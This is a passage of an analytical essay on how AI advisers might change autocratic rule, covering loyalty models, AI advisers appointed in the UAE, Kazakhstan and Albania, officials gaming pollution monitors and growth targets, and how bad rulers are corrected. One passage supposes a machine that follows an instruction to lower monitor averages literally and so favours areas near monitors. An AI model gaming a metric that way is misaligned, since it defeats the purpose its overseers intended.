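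### An adviser with nothing to gain

An obedient AI adviser has no prospects under the next ruler, so in the model its R is zero and it never hides a danger. The ruler therefore no longer has to give up competence to get loyalty. In the example he would choose an adviser of competence 1, which would cut his risk of falling from 8.8% to zero and his expected loss from 12.4% of the stakes to 3.2%. The remaining loss comes from playing safe when he needs to. Even an obedient AI of competence 0.69 would serve him as well as his best human choice, whose competence is 0.8.

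The result holds only if R is zero for everyone who can alter the machine's answer. An engineer who reads the machine's warning before the ruler does, and can delete it, knows as much as an adviser of competence 1. If his wage, fears and possible rewards are like those of the human adviser, he hides the warning 82% of the time and the ruler's risk of falling returns to 16.4%. The ruler then faces the same trade-off with the engineer as with the adviser, and has a reason to prefer a less competent engineer or a worse machine. R is also above zero for a foreign company that hopes to sell to the next government.

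The ruler doesn't need complete certainty, because with the figures in the example, a perfect machine still beats the best human adviser as long as the chance that someone suppresses a warning is below about 55%. That chance is hard to estimate. A disloyal adviser behaves exactly like a loyal one until he perceives a danger and the reward is high enough, so years of accurate reports in quiet times reveal little about him, or about the people who run a machine. The ruler could stage a false crisis to test them, but it would have to fool people who know his affairs well.

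A safer use of AI might be to check the human adviser. Egorov and Sonin extend their model to two advisers who read the situation independently. In their calculation, an adviser gains from betrayal only if the other betrays too, so each needs a larger reward before he will risk it, and the ruler can appoint more competent people. This fits a ruler who plays safe whenever either adviser warns him, but not the paper's rule that he plays safe only if both do, because one adviser's lie would then be enough to bring him down.

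If a ruler consults an obedient machine of competence 0.8 alongside a perfectly informed human adviser, and plays safe whenever either warns him, the adviser's lie succeeds only when the machine misses the danger, which happens one time in five. Otherwise the adviser loses his wage and suffers the punishment. He will lie only if 0.2R − 0.8 × 4 is more than 1, so the reward R he needs rises from 1 to 21, and only about 1.5% of advisers could expect that much. The ruler's expected loss is about 6% of the stakes. A little over half of that comes from playing safe when he needs to, and nearly all the rest comes from the machine's false alarms. This is worse than a perfect machine that nobody can tamper with, but far better than any human adviser alone. Used like this, AI would make it safe for the ruler to employ able ministers, unless the minister controlled the machine.

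All these gains go to the ruler. "Safe" in the model means safe for him, and the safe policy could be a concession to the opposition or mass arrests. The model does not include citizens. Replacing the weak adviser might benefit them in the many decisions that have nothing to do with the ruler's survival, such as where to build a dam, but it would also make the ruler harder to remove.

They might also face more repression. In the gentler equilibrium, a ruler spares his opponents partly because he may one day lose and want mercy himself. With a perfect and obedient adviser he never loses, so a reputation for killing does him no harm, and each execution means one less challenger to deal with. The model overstates the danger because it leaves out the other ways repression hurts real rulers. Still, an adviser that stops the decline in competence could remove the main reason for restraint.

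### Governments that have appointed AI advisers

Two governments whose rulers cannot be voted out have already given AI systems a formal role in decision-making. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of its Cabinet from January 2026. According to the announcement published by the Dubai Protocol Department, the system would also advise the boards of all federal entities and government companies. The newsletter Middle East AI News reported that the system had already been through successful trials with the Cabinet.

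In April 2026 the UAE government rebuilt the ministerial council that reviews policies before they reach the Cabinet and tasked it with expanding the use of AI across government, according to the Dubai Media Office. On 2 September the Cabinet launched a "Cabinet AI Advisor". Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026) describes 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact, make recommendations and work with ministers around the clock to follow up decisions.

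At the same meeting the Cabinet approved a system for issuing decisions with AI support, to keep work going and decide quickly. The AI's role could be anything from drafting a decree to settling its content, and Khaleej Times does not report who would sign. Two weeks later the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, chaired the first meeting of Abu Dhabi's Executive Council to use an AI platform of this kind, according to The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting to use agentic* (2026).

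The published accounts explain at length what these systems are for, but contain much less about what they have done, such as a case in which ministers dropped a plan because of the advice. In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, specialists from a government training programme stress that the system will not replace ministers' judgment. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, asks for clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability.

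The Emirati system is a limited test of the theory because it assists ministers rather than replacing them. An able assistant may make a minister chosen for loyalty more competent. If so, the ruler gets better advice without appointing anyone more dangerous, unless the assistant also makes the minister better at judging when to betray the ruler.

Kazakhstan has gone further on paper. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, presented a system called SKAI to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev as an independent member of its board of directors. SKAI has a vote, which covers strategic and financial decisions, according to *Your country’s sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* (Marabai, 2025). The fund's *Board of Directors* page lists SKAI after the human members, who include an assistant to the president. Fergana News, a Central Asian news site, asked whether the appointment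 would help the fund or was just a publicity stunt.

The official account of SKAI's first board meeting, Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), is inconclusive. SKAI reported that purchases from domestic producers had grown by 75% in a year to 721 billion tenge, and indicated that the fund would comfortably exceed its annual procurement plan. The account mentions no vote or objection by SKAI.

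That account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 producers for the first nine months of 2025, against 414 contracts with 516 producers a year earlier. If so, there would have been fewer contracts than producers in the earlier period, and the number of contracts would have risen seventeenfold in a year. The most likely explanation is a misprint or a change in the way someone counted, and the mistake may not have been SKAI's. But a good adviser would raise the inconsistency with the prime minister, who was chairing and had just stressed how much support for domestic producers mattered.

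SKAI's independence is also open to question. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), the system uses a Kazakh language model and draws on the board's decisions since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer at Kazakhtelecom, so the data stay in the country. Kazakhtelecom is in the fund's portfolio, so SKAI, an independent director, runs on a computer owned by a company the board is supposed to oversee.

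## Incentive failure among officials: orders carried out badly

A ruler who gets honest advice and decides well still depends on others to carry out the decision. In the dam example, the minister's contractors pumped half the cement and billed for all of it. Most officials who spoil an order are less brazen and do what their superiors reward, which is often not quite what the ruler wanted.

The best measurements come from studies of China, where the level above appoints the leaders of each province, city and county, and local governments carry out more than 80% of public spending. China's leader had a strong party around him for most of the years these studies cover, so they describe officials in a well-organised autocracy. Officials elsewhere game their targets too, but in democracies a newspaper or an opposition party may expose them.

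### Promotion contests

China's leadership has long promoted local officials partly according to how fast their economies grow. Such a contest suits a ruler who can't observe how hard officials work, because he only has to rank them. A slump in exports that hits every province alike doesn't change the ranking.

The contest also pushes targets up, as Chang, Wang and Xiong (2025) describe in *Taming Cycles*. If Beijing aims for 6% growth, a province may announce 7% to put pressure on its cities and leave itself a margin, and a city may announce 8%. A mayor who has fallen behind by July can't make local firms more productive by December, but he can start building a road, and China's rules let him count part of its value before it is finished.

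When a province's growth fell one percentage point short of its target, infrastructure investment rose by about 0.4% of GDP. In cities after 2010, the same shortfall was associated with extra debt of 0.76% of GDP. Chang and colleagues calculate that such shortfalls added 14% of GDP to local government debt between 2011 and 2019.

Much of the resulting growth was real, in that the projects were built, but GDP growth became a poor sign of prosperity. Between 2002 and 2008, a province whose GDP grew one percentage point faster also had retail sales that grew about 0.9 points faster. Between 2011 and 2019, that link almost vanished. Some of the reported growth was also invented. Liaoning, Inner Mongolia and Tianjin admitted in 2017 and 2018 that they had inflated their figures, and *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) found that prefectures narrowly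 met or beat their targets about five times as often as they narrowly missed them.

Competition for promotion may not bring able officials to the top. *The Limits of Meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2016) examined the promotion of mayors who had to enforce the One Child Policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to be promoted, but a measure of the same results that mayors could not manipulate did not predict promotion. On this task, the contest rewarded mayors for what they reported, regardless of how well they had enforced the policy.

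Beijing shares the blame for the debt with the officials because it tied everything to a growth figure. Chang and colleagues recommend more flexible targets, especially in a slowdown. This part of the problem was the ruler's misjudgment, and an adviser could have pointed it out.

### The multitask problem

Economists associate this kind of distortion with a 1991 article by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Someone with several duties neglects those that don't count towards his reward, and a stronger reward makes the neglect worse.

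Suppose a mayor has 100 working days to divide between cleaning the air and improving the schools. Each task has diminishing returns, so that the benefit is the square root of the days he spends on it. His superiors give him a score that puts some weight on each. He gets the highest score if he divides his time so that

days on air / days on schools = (weight on air / weight on schools)²

If the ruler cares equally about air and schools and the score reflects this, the mayor spends 50 days on each and the total benefit is 14.1. If the score counts only air, he spends all 100 days on it and the benefit falls to 10. If the score counts air four times as heavily as schools, he spends about 94 days on air and 6 on schools, and the benefit is 12.1. So even a score that badly undervalues schools avoids about half of the loss from leaving them out.

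The example leaves out cheating and assumes that the mayor works 100 days whatever the reward. Holmström and Milgrom pointed out that an employer who can't measure one of the tasks may do better to pay a flat salary. A flat salary has the same drawback here as in Prendergast's model.

### Clean air around the monitors

Automatic pollution monitors in China provided a test of this theory. Greenstone and colleagues found that reported PM10 rose by 35% once local officials could no longer alter the readings. Officials could still manipulate the air around the monitors.

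Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring*, used satellite estimates of fine particles across China from 2008 to 2017 to compare the air near monitors with air that no monitor recorded. Cities automated their monitors in three waves between 2012 and 2014. Before automation, pollution followed similar trends in both areas. Afterwards, it fell by 3.2% within 3 km of the monitors relative to areas farther away. Pollution in cities as a whole also fell, but by too little to distinguish from no change.

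*Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* (2025), a summary of the research, reports that 121 government documents from 72 cities ordered measures near the monitors, such as limits on coal and traffic. Satellites were 10.1% less likely to detect industrial heat within 3 km of a monitor than elsewhere, and the air there became more humid, which is consistent with water spraying. The gap between areas near monitors and those farther away was wider in cities that had falsified data before and where leaders had better prospects of promotion.

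A circle with a radius of 3 km covers about 28 square kilometres, so three monitors cover at most 85. A Chinese administrative city usually includes thousands of square kilometres of towns and countryside. The cleaning did improve the air for people who lived near a monitor. But monitors tend to be in richer urban districts, and the average reported to Beijing became a less accurate measure of air quality elsewhere in the city.

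The distortion was too small to discredit the whole campaign. A 2020 thesis, *Selective siting or strategic cleaning*, estimates that cleaning near monitors could account for 5% of the fall in fine particles that China recorded between 2011 and 2017.

*Informed Enforcement* (Axbard and Deng, 2020) found more encouraging results in 177 cities that got their first pollution monitors in 2015. The central government set the number of monitors by population and area, so the study could compare cities just above and just below a cut-off. One additional monitor increased penalties and other enforcement actions by about 20% and cut satellite-measured pollution across the whole city by about 3%. The median city had three monitors.

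The two findings are compatible if each new monitor extends the area where mayors benefit from cutting pollution. Axbard and Deng also found that monitors seemed to work only where mayors still had a chance of promotion. Ambition leads mayors both to spray water at monitors and to fine steelworks, so a ruler can't remove it to stop the tampering without also weakening enforcement.

### Who runs the monitors

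Automation did not stop cruder tampering. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers and took it out again when the readings became suspiciously low. In 2016 the environment ministry therefore handed nearly 1,500 stations to six private firms. The central government chose and paid the firms, and assigned each one cities in several distant provinces so that it would not grow close to any local government.

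According to *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026), local governments got around this by becoming the firms' customers. Cities also buy monitoring equipment and services for their own use. Before the reform, a city had a 12.5% chance of signing a contract with any given one of the six firms in a quarter. After the reform, that chance rose by 16.6 percentage points more for the firm that ran the city's monitors than for the other five. This happened only in cities whose leader was young enough to be eligible for promotion.

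After a city signed such a contract, the readings at its stations fell, but satellite measurements did not change. Local officials also penalised fewer polluting firms within 15 km of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion undid between 65% and 130% of the improvement from the reform in these cities.

Lin Yang, who led the 3.2% study, raised several objections in a discussion of the paper at a conference in 2026. The satellite figures are averages over a radius of about 10 km. If a workshop moves from 2 km to 8 km from the station, the station's reading falls without any fraud while the satellite average stays the same, which is also the pattern fraud would produce. A city may also hire the firm that already runs its national monitors because this is convenient. The contracts are small, so it isn't obvious that a firm would risk its business with the central government for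 one.

Collusion does happen, though. In Linfen in 2018, the authorities detained 16 people, including environmental officials and employees of the operating firm, for blocking inlets, spraying sensors and blowing air at them with electric fans. This tampering cut readings by 30% to 50%. Yang interprets the reform more hopefully, arguing that it made cheating more expensive because a local government that once altered readings for free now had to pay a contractor.

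Cheating on this scale requires accomplices. Harrison's *Forging Success* examined Soviet managers who falsified their accounts between 1943 and 1962 and found that they commonly conspired to do it. In China, firms make less efficient investments to help local governments beat growth targets, and receive more subsidies in return, according to *Excess Economic Growth and Firm Investment* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024).

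### Targets that rise with success

A target can also make officials do too little. Soviet planners raised a factory's target if it had exceeded the last one, a practice known as the ratchet effect. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*, a manager earned a bonus of 40% to 60% of his monthly salary for reaching the target, and more for exceeding it. But an excellent year made the next bonus harder to get.

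Suppose that a manager earns b for every tonne above the target, and that planners add a fraction k of any excess to the next target. If he produces one extra tonne this year and then returns to normal, his later targets are higher by k, then k(1 − k), and so on. If he discounts the future at a rate r and expects to stay in the job, the extra tonne is worth only

b · r / (r + k)

With r at 10% and k at one half, that is a sixth of the advertised bonus. He has good reason to produce a little over the target and leave the rest of his capacity unused. If he expects to leave next year, he keeps the full bonus and his successor faces the higher target.

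Economists have disputed how far planners adjusted targets in response to performance. In 1980 David Granick argued from statistics that Soviet planners did not, while *The ministry, plan changes, and the ratchet in planning* shows from East German data that planners there did so in part. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, describe it as conventional wisdom that managers respond to such adjustments by producing below capacity.

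The clearest measurement of people holding back comes from a laboratory experiment by Charness, Kuhn and Villeval. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* found that participants restricted their output substantially when they could expect an employer to demand more of those who produced more. They nearly stopped doing so when either employers or workers faced competition. The condition without competition is probably closer to the position of a Soviet factory manager, who had no rival state to work for, though the laboratory sessions lasted only a few hours and the stakes were much smaller.

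Chinese growth targets ratchet too. Chang and colleagues found that local governments raised them quickly in booms and lowered them slowly in slowdowns. The targets do eventually fall, and for 2026, 14 of China's 31 regions set lower ones than the year before while only one set a higher one, according to Semafor's *Chinese provinces reduce growth targets amid national downturn* (2026). But officials responded to the ratchet by borrowing to meet their targets, not by hiding their capacity.

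The ratchet also helps the ruler by discouraging officials from exaggerating their results. Xu, Xu and Si (2022), in *Bureaucrats, Tournament Competition, and Performance Manipulation*, found that Chinese city leaders exaggerate economic performance more as their first term goes on, and that exaggeration improves their chances of promotion. Part of what restrains them is that exaggeration also raises next year's target. A ruler who promised never to raise targets could expect officials to produce more but also to exaggerate more.

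### Targets that are harder to game

An AI adviser could help a ruler measure more things at once. Caixin Global's *Satellite Grid System Zeros In on Rogue Polluters* (2017) reported that China's environment ministry had done this for pollution that year without a modern AI system. It divided 28 northern cities into more than 36,000 squares of 9 square kilometres and used satellites to identify 3,600 pollution hot spots. A mayor whose superiors judge him on every square gains nothing by cleaning only three. An AI system could extend this kind of monitoring to other services by analysing photographs of potholes, clinic records or letters from parents. Such measures would be rough, but in the mayor's example even a score that undervalued schools recovered half of the loss.

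The ruler could also decide at random which duty to judge officials on, and not tell them in advance. Suppose he announces that he will toss a coin at the end of the year and judge the mayor on either air or schools. The mayor's best plan is to spend 50 days on each, as he would under a perfect score, and the ruler has to measure only one of them. If the mayor had fifty duties instead of two, an AI system would make it practical for the ruler to be ready to inspect any of them. The scheme fails if the mayor can find out early which duty will be judged, or if nobody can measure the duty, as with a judge's fairness.

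Copied errors are a danger here too, as with the county's invented harvest figure. Fisman and colleagues could have used pollution maps much more detailed than their satellite averages, but avoided them because the makers had used machine learning to combine satellite images with ground-station readings. If officials tamper with the stations, they also distort such a map, and its fine detail may make it look more trustworthy than the satellite averages.

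Better estimates might also overcome the ratchet. If the adviser estimates a factory's capacity from its machinery, electricity supply and workforce, the manager's own output no longer determines his target, so he gains nothing by holding back. But a ruler who uses the adviser to tie targets more tightly to past output makes things worse. If every excess tonne is added to the next target, k is 1 and the manager's reward for an extra tonne falls from a sixth of the bonus to an eleventh.

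### Weakness and waste that suit the ruler

The ruler would be glad to see the distortions described so far disappear, but he causes others on purpose. Egorov and Sonin observe that the bodies that process information for a democratic government, including military units, are often structured in autocracies in a way that makes them fail.

Armies are the clearest case. The purges and limits on training that Downes described are forms of what political scientists call coup-proofing, which also includes splitting an army into rival forces. In *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars*, Ulrich Pilster and Tobias Böhmelt (2011) compared armies in wars between 1967 and 1999 and found that the more a state had coup-proofed relative to its enemy, the worse it did on the battlefield. States that coup-proof heavily may have had poor armies anyway, so it helps to look at changes within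 one country.

Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) describes how Saddam Hussein restricted his officers for much of Iraq's war with Iran. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in 1986, he let commanders make more decisions and had selected units train hard for large operations. In April 1988 they retook Faw in about a day and a half. Iraq also used chemical weapons and had American intelligence, so the reforms were not the only reason it won. Saddam gave his generals more freedom once he feared Iran more than he feared them, and he did not need an adviser to tell him what had been wrong with his army.

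Keeping the army weak is a precaution against an incentive failure, since a ruler with faithful officers would not need to do it. An AI adviser could perhaps find a less damaging precaution, or show the ruler that he is exaggerating the danger, but it can't make the officers faithful.

Corruption can serve the ruler in the same way. Suppose he needs a general's loyalty and gives the general's brother a monopoly on cement. Cement costs $50 a tonne to make, and at that price the country would buy 100,000 tonnes a year. The brother charges $75 and sells 50,000 tonnes, which earns him $1.25 million. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, buyers lose about $1.9 million by paying more or going without, or $1.50 for every dollar the brother earns.

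A good adviser would suggest that the ruler pay the brother $1.25 million in cash and let the price fall. The ruler may well refuse, because other generals would notice a cash payment and ask for one too. An illegal privilege also gives the ruler leverage over the person who enjoys it. The political scientist Keith Darden described how the Ukrainian state under President Leonid Kuchma tolerated corruption, collected evidence of it and used the threat of prosecution to keep officials obedient. A ruler of that kind would welcome an AI system that detected every bribe, but he would use it to collect more evidence and let the bribery continue.

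An official's theft is an incentive failure only if it goes against what the ruler wants. If the ruler in the dam example had given the minister the cement contract to keep the garrison loyal, there would have been no incentive failure, although the dam would have leaked just as badly.

### Advising officials or replacing them

An AI adviser would not replace the officials who carry out orders. In March 2026 China's State Taxation Administration reported on a yearlong campaign against local governments that attracted investors with deals that broke national rules. It sent 389 leads to local tax bureaus, according to Caixin Global's *China Intensifies Crackdown on Illicit Local Tax Incentives* (2026). An AI system could have produced many more leads, but bureau staff would still have had to follow them up.

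Officials may prefer to get rid of a system that monitors them. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on Zero Trust, an AI system Chinese researchers had built to find corrupt officials by comparing government databases. It had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, but only about 30 counties and cities had tried it, and several had already switched it off.

The alternative is a machine that assesses the tax, awards the contract or issues the permit itself. This could remove the incentive problem for that decision, because a machine has no promotion to gain by favouring the squares around a monitor. But it would still favour them if it were told to lower the monitors' average and followed that instruction literally. A ruler who replaces a mayor with software needs either software that interprets his instructions as he intended or instructions that cover everything he cares about. People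 would still have to do the physical work, such as pumping cement.

So far governments have mostly used AI to assist officials. In February 2025 the Futian district of Shenzhen introduced 70 "digital employees", built on a DeepSeek model, for work such as checking documents and sorting citizens' requests. Each has a human guardian who answers for what it does. National guidelines issued that October told government departments to use large models as aids and warned against adopting them for show, which suggests that officials had been doing so. Researchers measured how the monitors affected what officials deliver, but nobody seems to have done the same for these AI tools.

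In September 2025 the prime minister of Albania, which holds contested elections, gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister for public procurement. The prime minister, Edi Rama, promised tenders free of corruption. In December a court reportedly placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The people who control such a system can be as open to bribery as the officials it replaces, though the arrests don't show that anyone tampered with Diella.

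Replacing officials with software also leaves an autocrat with fewer posts to give out in return for support. If software collected the customs duties, he would gain revenue but could no longer reward a general's brother with the customs house. He is therefore likely to start by automating posts that are worth little to anyone who could threaten him.

If machines can also do the work of soldiers and police, the ruler has fewer people to pay and fewer reasons to hand out monopolies or keep his army weak. An adviser could not bring about this change, however good its advice. But whoever operates the machines could overthrow him with far fewer accomplices than a general needs, so he would have strong reason to choose that person for loyalty and divide control of the machines among rivals.

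## Correction failure: bad policies and bad rulers that stay

A mistake usually does little harm if the government reverses it within a month, whatever caused it, but it can ruin a country if it lasts for twenty years. Either the ruler can change the policy and stay in office, or somebody can remove him and let a successor change it.

Francisco Franco took nearly twenty years to abandon an economic policy that failed, and he stayed in power throughout. After winning the Spanish civil war in 1939, he tried to make the country self-sufficient. By the mid-1950s Spain had inflation, a government deficit and too little foreign currency, and workers and students were protesting. When the economic reformers he appointed in 1957 proposed giving up self-sufficiency, he agreed, although it went against his beliefs. In *Making Autocracy Work*, Besley and Kudamatsu (2007) looked for a group inside the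 regime that could have forced him to do this and found none, so the change depended on Franco himself.

Any correction needs someone who sees the error, someone who can safely say so and someone with the power to act. A ruler can reverse his own policy once he hears about the error and is willing to admit it. Removing him is harder, because several people have to act together and the first to speak may get no support, as happened to Mao's defence minister at the Lushan conference in 1959.

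Suppose that each year there is a 90% chance that somebody near the top sees that a policy is failing, a 50% chance that he dares to say so, and a 20% chance that someone with the power to act then does. The chance of correction is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9% a year, so the mistake lasts about 11 years on average. An AI adviser that always noticed and reported the failure would raise the first two figures to 100%, cutting the average to five years. But if nobody has both the power and the will to act, the chance of correction is zero, even if everyone understands the problem.

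### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *From the archives* (1988), an article for The Economist, that political theorists should ask how to organise a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence, instead of asking who should rule, as they had since Plato. In Der Spiegel (1987), he wrote that there are only two forms of state, those where people can do this and those where they can't.

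Popper defended democracy because voters can dismiss a government, though he said that they often misjudge one. He also objected to benevolent dictators, because they take away everyone else's responsibility. Better advice can't answer that objection, which is about rights and duties. His argument about dismissal, however, bears directly on competence. An AI adviser offers a wiser ruler as a new answer to Plato's question of who should rule, but Popper would reply that any ruler will sometimes be wrong.

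Popper's division is too simple in one respect. He had in mind citizens dismissing a government, but in some autocracies a few insiders can dismiss the leader without bloodshed and keep power themselves.

### When insiders can remove the leader

Besley and Kudamatsu call this group the selectorate. It might be a politburo, a circle of generals or a royal court. In their model, the leader chooses between a policy that benefits everyone and one that brings him a private gain, such as a bribe. Some leaders are honest and would never take the bribe, but the insiders can't tell in advance which ones. If they remove a leader who took it, they might lose power to the rest of the population in the upheaval. They therefore remove him only if

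(1 − P) · S < g · V

P is the chance that they keep power after removing him, S is what each of them would lose if outsiders took over, g is the chance that the next leader is honest, and V is what good policy is worth to each person.

Suppose the insiders' positions are worth 100 to them under a bad leader. Replacing him would raise that value by 30% if they kept power, but they would lose 600 if they didn't. They should then remove him only when they are more than 95% sure of keeping power. Insiders who owe their positions to him are never that sure, so they put up with him however badly he governs.

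Guinea seems to have been such a case. Ahmed Sékou Touré ruled it from independence in 1958 until his death in 1984, and income per head shrank by about 0.7% a year. His party's leaders were supposed to choose a successor, but army officers seized power eight days after he died and dissolved the party. If the party's leaders had expected this, they had good reason not to depose him.

After António de Oliveira Salazar fell into a coma in 1968, Portugal's president, a retired admiral, dismissed him and appointed a new prime minister, who governed until 1974. Besley and Kudamatsu infer that the armed forces could have safely removed Salazar earlier, which may have kept him attentive to the economy.

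Only a handful of such cases exist, and they don't all fit. Spain also did well under Franco, yet his death led to democracy.

The threat of removal works on a ruler who could govern better but chooses not to. It doesn't sway a ruler who sincerely believes in a policy that will fail, because he expects the policy to succeed. Insiders can correct him only by removing him.

Besley and Kudamatsu also looked at how often leaders changed. They called an autocracy economically successful if it grew faster than 80% of all regimes, democracies included, and found 35. In a given year, the chance of a new leader was 13% in these regimes, 7% in other autocracies and 26% in democracies. This is a correlation, and a growing economy may make insiders confident enough to change leaders. Turnover was unrelated to success in health or education. Besley and Kudamatsu suggest insiders care less about these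 because they can pay for their own doctors and schools.

Jones and Olken's study of leaders who died in office found that simply changing the ruler doesn't help on average. It has to be someone's job to notice that a ruler is bad and pick a better one.

Nyrup (2020), in *The Myth of the Benevolent Autocrat?*, came closer to isolating the effect of constraints by following individual autocrats over time. The same dictator had better economic results when a strong elite or an organised civil society constrained him. After a severe recession, only constrained autocrats faced political consequences. Growth was better after coups that passed power in an orderly way to a constrained new autocrat, but not after coups that left the country unstable.

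Only pressure from civil society was associated with improvements in infant mortality and schooling, which fits the idea that insiders neglect services they don't use. Some of the causation could still run the other way, because a ruler who expects trouble may remove the constraints on him before the economy declines.

### Long reigns and missing heirs

There is evidence that when nobody can remove a ruler, results get worse the longer he stays. *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) found that in 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009, the longer a ruler had been in office, the lower the growth, the higher the inflation and the weaker the democratic institutions. In Ivory Coast, Zaire and Zimbabwe, income per head held up in the early years of a long reign and then fell a long way. In Libya, despite the oil, income per head in 2008 was only a third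 of its level in the mid-1960s, before Muammar Gaddafi took power.

Blattman and colleagues found no such harm from tenure in a worldwide sample that pooled dictators with elected leaders, so the effect may be mostly regional. The effect was particularly strong in young states and, more surprisingly, in single-party regimes, so having a ruling party isn't enough to protect a country.

Papaioannou and van Zanden offer two explanations. The first is that advisers stop telling the ruler the truth, which an AI system might partly remedy. The second is that an ageing ruler expects fewer years in power, so he has less reason to invest and more reason to loot. In the journal version, *The dictator effect* (2014), they replace the second explanation with a change in the ruler's personality. They call this the winner effect, a term from popular psychology for what success and power do to a person.

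A ruler could limit the damage by handing over to a successor, but he has good reasons not to. Egorov and Sonin point out that a successor may have a lot of power over the fate of the man he replaces. Having no successor is also dangerous, because it unsettles everyone who depends on the regime. They list ageing leaders in Egypt, Libya, Tunisia, Zimbabwe and elsewhere who for years gave no power to a designated heir, and whose succession plans eventually failed. Robert Mugabe was 93 when the Zimbabwean army forced him out in 2017, days after he sacked the vice-president who then replaced him.

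### Three parties that changed their leaders

Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him without killing anyone. In October 1964 they called him back to Moscow from a holiday on the Black Sea and confronted him with his failures, including poor harvests, constant reorganisations and his rudeness to them. The party's Central Committee approved his removal the next day, and he retired on a pension. Officials hated his division of the party into industrial and agricultural branches, and his successors undid it within about a month.

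All three conditions held. The men around Khrushchev had to work with his reorganisations every day. They could talk fairly safely because the head of the KGB was on their side. The Central Committee had real power over the leader, as it had shown in 1957 by blocking an earlier attempt to depose him.

The same committee then let Leonid Brezhnev stay for 18 years, until he died in office in 1982 after a long and visible decline. Brezhnev had learned from his predecessor's fall and left officials in their jobs. His colleagues had the power to remove him but little wish to, because insiders use that power for their own benefit and the stagnation under him was comfortable for them.

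Under Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party, a president served one six-year term, chose his successor and left office. This kind of rotation removes a bad president even if nobody sees his errors or dares to mention them.

Mexico's limit of one six-year term removed a bad president only when his term ended. When the oil price weakened in 1981, President José López Portillo kept borrowing abroad. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its debts, and in September he nationalised the banks. He still served his full term. His successor, Miguel de la Madrid, took office in December, cut spending and later opened the country to trade. De la Madrid's successor sold the banks. The rule limited the damage a bad president could do, but it also forced good presidents to leave after six years.

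China began to rotate its leaders after Mao died in 1976. Mao's successor, Hua Guofeng, tried to continue Mao's policies. According to Besley and Kudamatsu, dissatisfied members of the Politburo gradually shifted power to Deng Xiaoping, and Hua gave up the chairmanship of the party in 1981. In 2002 Jiang Zemin reportedly asked his colleagues to let him stay on as general secretary, and they refused.

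Between those dates, the party's leaders also dismissed two general secretaries, Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989. They blamed both men for their economic policies and for tolerating student protests. Whether the dismissals corrected errors depends on whether one shares the leaders' aims. Deng held no top post, and it is unclear whether anyone could have disciplined him.

Egorov and Sonin date the end of regular leadership rotation in China to 2019. The legislature had abolished the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, and Xi Jinping began a third term as party leader in 2022. The rotation depended on insiders' continued support because they could agree to end it.

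### Where democracies fail to correct

Elections don't guarantee correction either. In a footnote to their paper on Ukraine, Egorov and Sonin cite the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a war that a democracy started partly because its government badly underestimated the cost of the civil war and reconstruction that followed. Voters re-elected George W. Bush in 2004, and the troops didn't leave until 2011, under Barack Obama, who had opposed the invasion. The war did much more harm in Iraq than in the United States, so American voters had less reason to end it sooner.

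Popper worried that a party could lose its majority and stay in office by forming a coalition with a small party, so that a leader whom most voters had just rejected would go on governing. He preferred two-party systems for this reason, though they also have a weakness when voters are divided into hostile camps.

In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, a democratic incumbent has less reason to govern well if half the voters would never support his side, because good policy wins him few votes. An autocracy with secure insiders can then outperform a democracy on policies that benefit everybody. Besley and Kudamatsu still rank responsive democracies first and autocracies whose leaders nobody can remove last.

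Voters can also make the mistake of removing the politicians who believe in democracy, a possibility that Project Syndicate's *Democracy without democrats* discusses. The winners may then make sure that nobody can vote them out, which would end the bloodless removal of rulers that Popper valued.

### What an obedient adviser could correct

An AI adviser can make it easier for a ruler to correct himself. In the dam example, the ruler refused repairs that would have taken a year. An adviser that monitored the pressure in the bank from the first day of filling might have recommended repairs when they would have taken six weeks, and the ruler might have agreed without being forced. The adviser could also help him save face, for instance by suggesting he announce the repairs as a planned second stage. A better-informed Franco might have given up self-sufficiency in 1949 instead of 1959.

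This works when the ruler wants to know, or at least wants to avoid the consequences. If he has made up his mind, the adviser can repeat its warning until he tells it to stop. An obedient adviser cannot overrule him, replace him, or tell his colleagues to replace him.

An AI adviser may even leave fewer people able to correct the ruler. Khrushchev's colleagues knew how badly his policies were working because they ran the departments that carried them out. If an AI does this work and reports only to the ruler, his colleagues learn less about his mistakes and have less evidence to use against him.

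The greater danger is that the adviser helps a bad ruler stay. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, a corrupt leader behaves well because the insiders might otherwise remove him, but he can also pay to crush them. The threat then deters him only as far as crushing them is expensive. He turns down a bribe if it is smaller than

V + the cost of losing office or the cost of crushing the insiders, whichever is less

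Suppose the bribes in the example above range evenly from 100 to 900, and the insiders have a 97% chance of keeping power after removing the ruler. Losing office then costs him about 490, which is the average bribe he would be offered later (500), minus what he could expect from a possibly honest successor (30), plus the risk that his whole group loses power (18). If he can't crush the insiders, he refuses bribes up to about 590, or 61% of those offered.

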